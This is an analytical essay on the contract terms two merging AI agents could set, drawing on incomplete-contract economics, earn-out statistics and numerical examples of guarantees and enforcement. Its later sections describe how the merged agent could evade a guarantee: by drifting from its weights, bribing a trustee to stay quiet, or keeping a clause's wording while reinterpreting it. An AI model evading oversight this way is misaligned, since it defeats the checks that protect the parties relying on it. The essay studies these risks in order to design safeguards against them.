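Suppose B expects 30 units from the merger without a guarantee and needs 40 to accept. A and B agree that B's side will receive at least g units, and someone will enforce this with probability q. If enforcement fails, B gets 30. B accepts if

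q × g + (1 − q) × 30 ≥ 40,

which means that g must be at least 30 + 10/q. A guarantee of 40 is enough only if enforcement is certain. At q = 0.8 it has to be 42.5, and at q = 0.5 it has to be 50. Below q = 1/7, even a promise of everything fails. This assumes linear utility and a total of 100 units. Under logarithmic utility, B needs more, because it gives extra weight to the chance of being left with 30.

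| Chance of enforcement | Guarantee B needs (linear utility) | Guarantee B needs (logarithmic utility) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 42.5 | 43.0 |
| 50% | 50 | 53.3 |
| 33% | 60 | 71.1 |
| 25% | 70 | 94.8 |
| 20% | 80 | no guarantee is enough |
| 14% (1/7) | 100 | no guarantee is enough |

If A also has linear utility, weak enforcement does not make the deal worse for A. At the lowest guarantee B accepts, B always expects 40 units and A expects 60, because under weaker enforcement A promises more but delivers it less often.

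But a larger guarantee also gives the merged agent more reason to evade it. Suppose enforcement is 90% likely for a guarantee barely above 30 units, and becomes 2 percentage points less likely with each further unit. At a guarantee of 42.5, enforcement is only 65% likely, so B expects about 38 units and refuses. Only guarantees between 50 and 55 units raise B's expected amount to at least 40. If the starting probability were 85% instead of 90%, no guarantee would be enough.

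B can accept a much lower guarantee if the bad outcome is not certain. In the earlier case of a 60% chance that B ends with 30 units instead of 50, the merger is worth 38 units to B. A guarantee of about 34.2 units, with an 80% chance of being enforced, adds the 2 units needed to raise this to 40.

The parties also have to choose between a share and a fixed amount. If drift destroys a fifth of the total, a 40% share brings B only 32 units. A fixed 40 units would still cover B's outside option, but A's side would bear the whole loss, falling from 60 units to 40.

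### Control over what the contract leaves open

A charter can't mention everything that will matter to B. Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not settle what happens in some circumstances. *Incomplete Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Aghion and Holden, 2011) attributes this mainly to the limits of human reasoning, since people cannot anticipate every contingency.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, ask who decides in those circumstances. They distinguish specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else, and they define ownership as holding the residual rights. In their example, a publisher orders a certain number of copies of a book from a printer and later learns that another print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't mention further runs, the owner of the printing press decides whether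 to print more.

Grossman and Hart point out that a company that buys its supplier can't commit to intervening only when that helps, even if it keeps the old owner on as manager, pays the old contract price for every delivery and lets the manager keep the subsidiary's profit. If it could, the merged company could do everything the two separate companies did, and also step in whenever that helped. But the power to intervene is a residual right, so by definition no contract has spelled out its limits. The manager, who has lost control, will put less effort into the business. One firm should therefore buy another only if gaining control improves its own management by more than losing control harms the other's.

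When two AIs merge completely, the new agent acquires all the residual rights, which are the rights to decide whatever the charter leaves out. The energy clause is a specific right that B has kept, but if a new resource replaces energy, the merged agent decides how to share it. That does B no harm while the weights stay equal, since the agent is not a self-interested owner like the one in Grossman and Hart's model. If the weights change, the agent will use the new weights to decide everything the charter doesn't cover.

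Incomplete contracts also lead to the hold-up problem, in which one side makes an investment that is useful only within the relationship and the other then demands better terms. Suppose the merger can produce 100 units only if B first spends 12 units converting its factories to suit the new machine. The merger is still worthwhile, because it leaves a surplus of 20 − 12 = 8 units. A promises B 54 units, which would leave B with 42 after the conversion. But once B has converted the factories, A can insist on an equal split, leaving B with 50 − 12 = 38 units, less than it would have had alone. If B foresees this, it won't convert the factories unless A provides some of the 12 units in advance.

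A well-known example of a hold-up is Fisher Body, which had an exclusive contract to supply General Motors with car bodies. When demand rose sharply in the 1920s, Fisher Body supposedly used its position to charge more for the additional bodies. General Motors bought the company in 1926, on this account to escape the hold-up. The economist Ronald Coase disputed the account. Merging with A would similarly protect B from A demanding more as a separate agent, but B would also lose its power to refuse.

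### Contracts written in payoffs

*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) argues that unforeseen events need not matter. If two parties can't describe future events but can estimate what those events will be worth to each of them, they can write the contract in terms of these payoffs and fill in the physical details later. For instance, a buyer and a seller may know that they will want to trade a good worth a certain sum, but not yet know which good. They can agree that the seller will describe a good when the time comes, and that the buyer will either pay the sum or reject the good and pay nothing. This gives the seller an incentive to offer the right good.

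This is a serious challenge to the argument for refusing a merger. To work backward from the future, B has to estimate its payoffs, such as ending up with 30 units, and Maskin and Tirole's argument requires that same ability. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) discusses the same tension in economic models, which assume that people are rational enough to foresee their payoffs but unable to write contracts that use this foresight.

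The difficult part is getting the parties to report payoffs honestly. Maskin and Tirole solve this with a procedure based on fines. Suppose A has to report which projects are possible and what each is worth to both sides, and it claims that a project worth 45 units to it is worth only 30. If B challenges the claim, A immediately pays B a fine of 50 units. B then offers A a choice between the project and 35 units without the project. If A's claim were true, it would take the 35 units. Instead it chooses the project, which exposes the lie. A has no reason to choose otherwise, because it has already paid the fine. If A takes the 35 units, the challenge fails and B pays twice the fine to a third party, which deters false challenges. Since A can foresee this, it tells the truth from the start and nobody pays a fine.

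In practice the parties would rarely need to describe every possible project. Maskin and Tirole add a first step in which one party proposes a single action. The other can accept it or pay a small fee to start the full procedure.

Their result has limits even if everyone keeps to the contract. In one of their examples, a worker makes a widget that turns out blue if the worker tried hard and red if not. A contract based on color could reward effort precisely, but one written in payoffs can't, because the color doesn't affect anyone's payoffs. Similarly, a pattern in the merged agent's records might show that it has stopped trying to serve B, but if the pattern doesn't affect anyone's payoffs, B would have to describe it in advance.

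### Renegotiation and the missing challenger

The most common objection to Maskin and Tirole's procedure is that the parties can renegotiate. Suppose A deliberately takes the 35 units so that B's valid challenge fails. A loses 10 units by doing this, because the project was worth 45. B now owes 100 units to the third party, but A and B would both rather keep that money between them. If they cancel the contract and split the money equally, A gets 50 units and is 40 better off than if it had chosen honestly. B has gained nothing by challenging, so A can lie safely.

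*Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1988) concludes that the parties' freedom to cancel a contract and negotiate a new one severely limits how the contract can provide for its own revision. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (Hart and Moore, 1999) answers Maskin and Tirole's criticisms with a model in which contracts remain incomplete, and argues that the proposed solution fails when renegotiation can't be ruled out.

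Maskin and Tirole reply that rational parties should be able to rule out renegotiation, as people already do when they set up irrevocable trusts. A court normally acts only if one party sues, so it won't stop two parties who both want to tear up their agreement. But they could register the contract publicly and carry out the procedure before an arbitrator. They could also include a clause under which anyone who produces evidence of a second contract collects a large penalty from the other party. Each would then be tempted to report the other, so neither would risk signing a second contract. Hart pointed out to them that the parties might still get around this by dealing through a middleman.

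They also show that renegotiation does less damage if the parties dislike risk. Suppose that when B's challenge fails, a coin toss decides whether B pays A 30 units or receives 30 from A. If A has linear utility, the toss is worth nothing to A, so A has no reason to make a valid challenge fail. If B has logarithmic utility and 40 units, facing the toss is as good for B as having about 26.5 units for certain. That is equivalent to losing about 13.5 units, so B won't make false challenges. Maskin and Tirole show that the toss can still deter false challenges even if the parties foresee it and renegotiate beforehand.

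Another difficulty is that the procedure assumes both parties know the payoffs and each knows the other knows them. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, find that in a standard procedure of this type, even arbitrarily small departures from this shared knowledge prevent truthful reporting. They also argue that outside options can help, and that owning an asset can provide one. This gives B a reason to keep an asset of its own even if it has an elaborate contract.

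After Dai's kind of merger, neither A nor B is left to renegotiate, which removes the most common objection to Maskin and Tirole. But B is also no longer there to challenge a false report. A trustee could do this for B, but a trustee with the authority to bring and settle challenges could also make a private deal with the merged agent. An irrevocable trust partly solves this, because the trustee can enforce the terms but not change them.

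### Evidence from company acquisitions

Companies often use outcome-based terms when one buys another. In an earn-out, the buyer pays part of the price later, and only if the acquired business reaches agreed results, such as a level of sales or the approval of a drug. The seller is in roughly B's position, because it has handed over the company and the rest of its payment depends on how the new owner runs it.

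SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026) reports how common these terms are in purchases of private companies. The firm represents shareholders after they sell, and its figures come mainly from deals it has worked on.

| Type of deal | Share with an earn-out, 2014–2022 | Share with an earn-out, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All deals outside the life sciences | 17% | 24% |
| Biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies | 72% | 78% |
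| Technology companies | 14% | 22% |
| Deals of $50 million or less, outside the life sciences | 23% | 30% |
| Deals above $750 million, outside the life sciences | 5% | 6% |

SRS Acquiom links the increase to persistent gaps between what buyers and sellers think a company is worth. An earn-out lets the parties bet on that disagreement, as Alice and Bob did with the cake. Earn-outs are most common where a clear event, such as the result of a drug trial, will settle the question.

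Sellers usually receive much less than the maximum earn-out. In a set of 100 deals outside the life sciences that closed between 2021 and mid-2024, 59% of the earn-outs had paid something, but sellers had received only 21% of the maximum. When an earn-out paid anything, sellers typically received about half of the maximum. In the life sciences, sellers had received some payment for 22% of the milestones that had come due.

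At 21 cents on the dollar, B would need a promise of about 48 units above the 30 it expects anyway to gain the missing 10. That comparison is too harsh, because the maximum in an earn-out often rewards an excellent result, while B wants only a floor. Many drugs also fail no matter who owns them. SRS Acquiom gives no rate of disputes, and its figures do not separate targets missed despite the buyer's best efforts from targets missed because the buyer neglected the business or manipulated the results. The figures show that sellers should discount such promises heavily, but not how much of the discount is due to bad faith.

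Many of these contracts don't rely on results alone, and a buyer may also have to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the milestones. SRS Acquiom notes that recent Delaware court decisions have drawn more attention to this duty. The duty resembles a goal-based clause because it concerns what the buyer tries to do. Sellers want it because a buyer could otherwise shelve a drug and owe nothing. But a judge then has to decide what counts as reasonable, which is much harder than checking whether a regulator approved the drug.

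Earn-outs are also short. According to ABF Journal, a finance trade publication, none in the 2024 deals outside the life sciences had a performance period longer than four years. In that time the seller still exists, the courts are stronger than the buyer, and the words of the contract keep their meaning. A merger between AIs might have to last for centuries without any of these advantages.

### What a measurable promise costs

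The merged agent can follow the energy clause and still produce less value for B than it could. Suppose B's charter names two kinds of projects. A unit of energy spent on the first kind produces 1 unit of value for B and nothing for A. On the second kind, it produces 0.6 for B and 0.3 for A. With equal weights and linear utility, the merged agent prefers the first kind for B's energy, because 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 is more than 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. With weights of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, the first kind is worth 0.3 to the merged agent and the second is worth 0.39, so it spends all 40 units of B's energy on the second kind. B gets 24 units of value and A gets 72.

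The clause still helps B, since an agent with these weights and linear utility would otherwise have given everything to A. It works better when the projects are useless to A, because an agent that still gives B's goal some weight then has no reason to waste the energy. But if drift has erased B's goal, the agent has no reason to run the projects well. B could add more measures, such as the number of species in its wetlands, but each would take effort to check and might also be open to manipulation.

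A and B may also have a reason to keep the number of measures small. In *Contractual contingencies and renegotiation*, Dewatripont and Maskin find that a firm's owner and manager can sometimes do better by deliberately restricting what the owner can monitor, because they may renegotiate their contract later. In that relationship one side knows things the other doesn't, so the finding may not carry over to A and B, but it suggests that a simple clause is not always second best.

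Rigidity is a bigger problem the longer a merger lasts. Suppose the projects in B's charter become 1% less useful to B each year, as better ways of serving its goal appear. After 29 years, 40% of the energy is worth less to B than the 30 units it expected without any guarantee. The agreement could let someone update the list of projects, but that person would hold one of Grossman and Hart's residual rights. If the merged agent holds it, capture can affect the charter too. If a trustee holds it, B has to worry about drift in the trustee.

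A fixed floor can also prevent useful transfers between the two sides. Suppose again that the merged agent will make a discovery that doubles what each unit achieves for one side's goal, and that either side is equally likely to benefit. With square-root utility, an agent free to divide everything gives each side prospects as good as getting 75 units for certain. Guaranteeing each side 40% of the resources lowers this only to 74.6, and a rigid 50/50 split lowers it to 72.9. The loss is much larger with linear utility. An unrestricted agent then gives everything to the favored side, so each side expects 100 units. With a 40% floor, the favored side gets 2 × 60 = 120 and the other gets 40, an average of 80. A lower floor reduces these losses but also gives each side less protection.

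### Who enforces the clause

The probability q in the guarantee calculation depends on who checks the results and what they can do about a violation. Before the merger, B could check and respond itself. Afterward, someone else has to read the meter, bring a complaint and make the merged agent give up the energy. Reading a meter takes far less skill than judging whether an agent still gives B's goal half the weight, so a fairly simple court could do it, or an enforcer that A and B build together. Either would still have to be strong enough to force the merged agent to comply.

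A trustee also needs a reason to complain. Suppose the merged agent has 100 units of energy and gives B's projects 30 instead of the agreed 40, and the trustee would earn a tenth of anything it recovers. The trustee would gain 1 unit by complaining, but the merged agent could offer it 2 units to keep quiet and still keep 8 of the 10 it withheld. B could adapt Maskin and Tirole's penalty clause by appointing two trustees and promising each a large reward for exposing a private deal by the other. This makes bribery riskier, but only if someone other than the merged agent pays the rewards.

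A and B could also build the clause into the merged agent, as a limit on what it may do while pursuing the compromise. The agent would then have its own reason to keep to the 40%, without an outside enforcer. The limit can drift like any other part of the agent's goal, but it is probably easier to preserve than B's whole utility function. Suppose a complete description of that function has 1,000 parts, the clause and its list of projects have 10, and each part has a 0.01% chance of an uncorrected error whenever the agent builds a successor. After ten successors, the full description has a 37% chance of being free of errors, and the clause has a 99% chance. As with redundant copies, this works only if the errors are independent, and the merged agent could still keep the clause's wording but reinterpret it.
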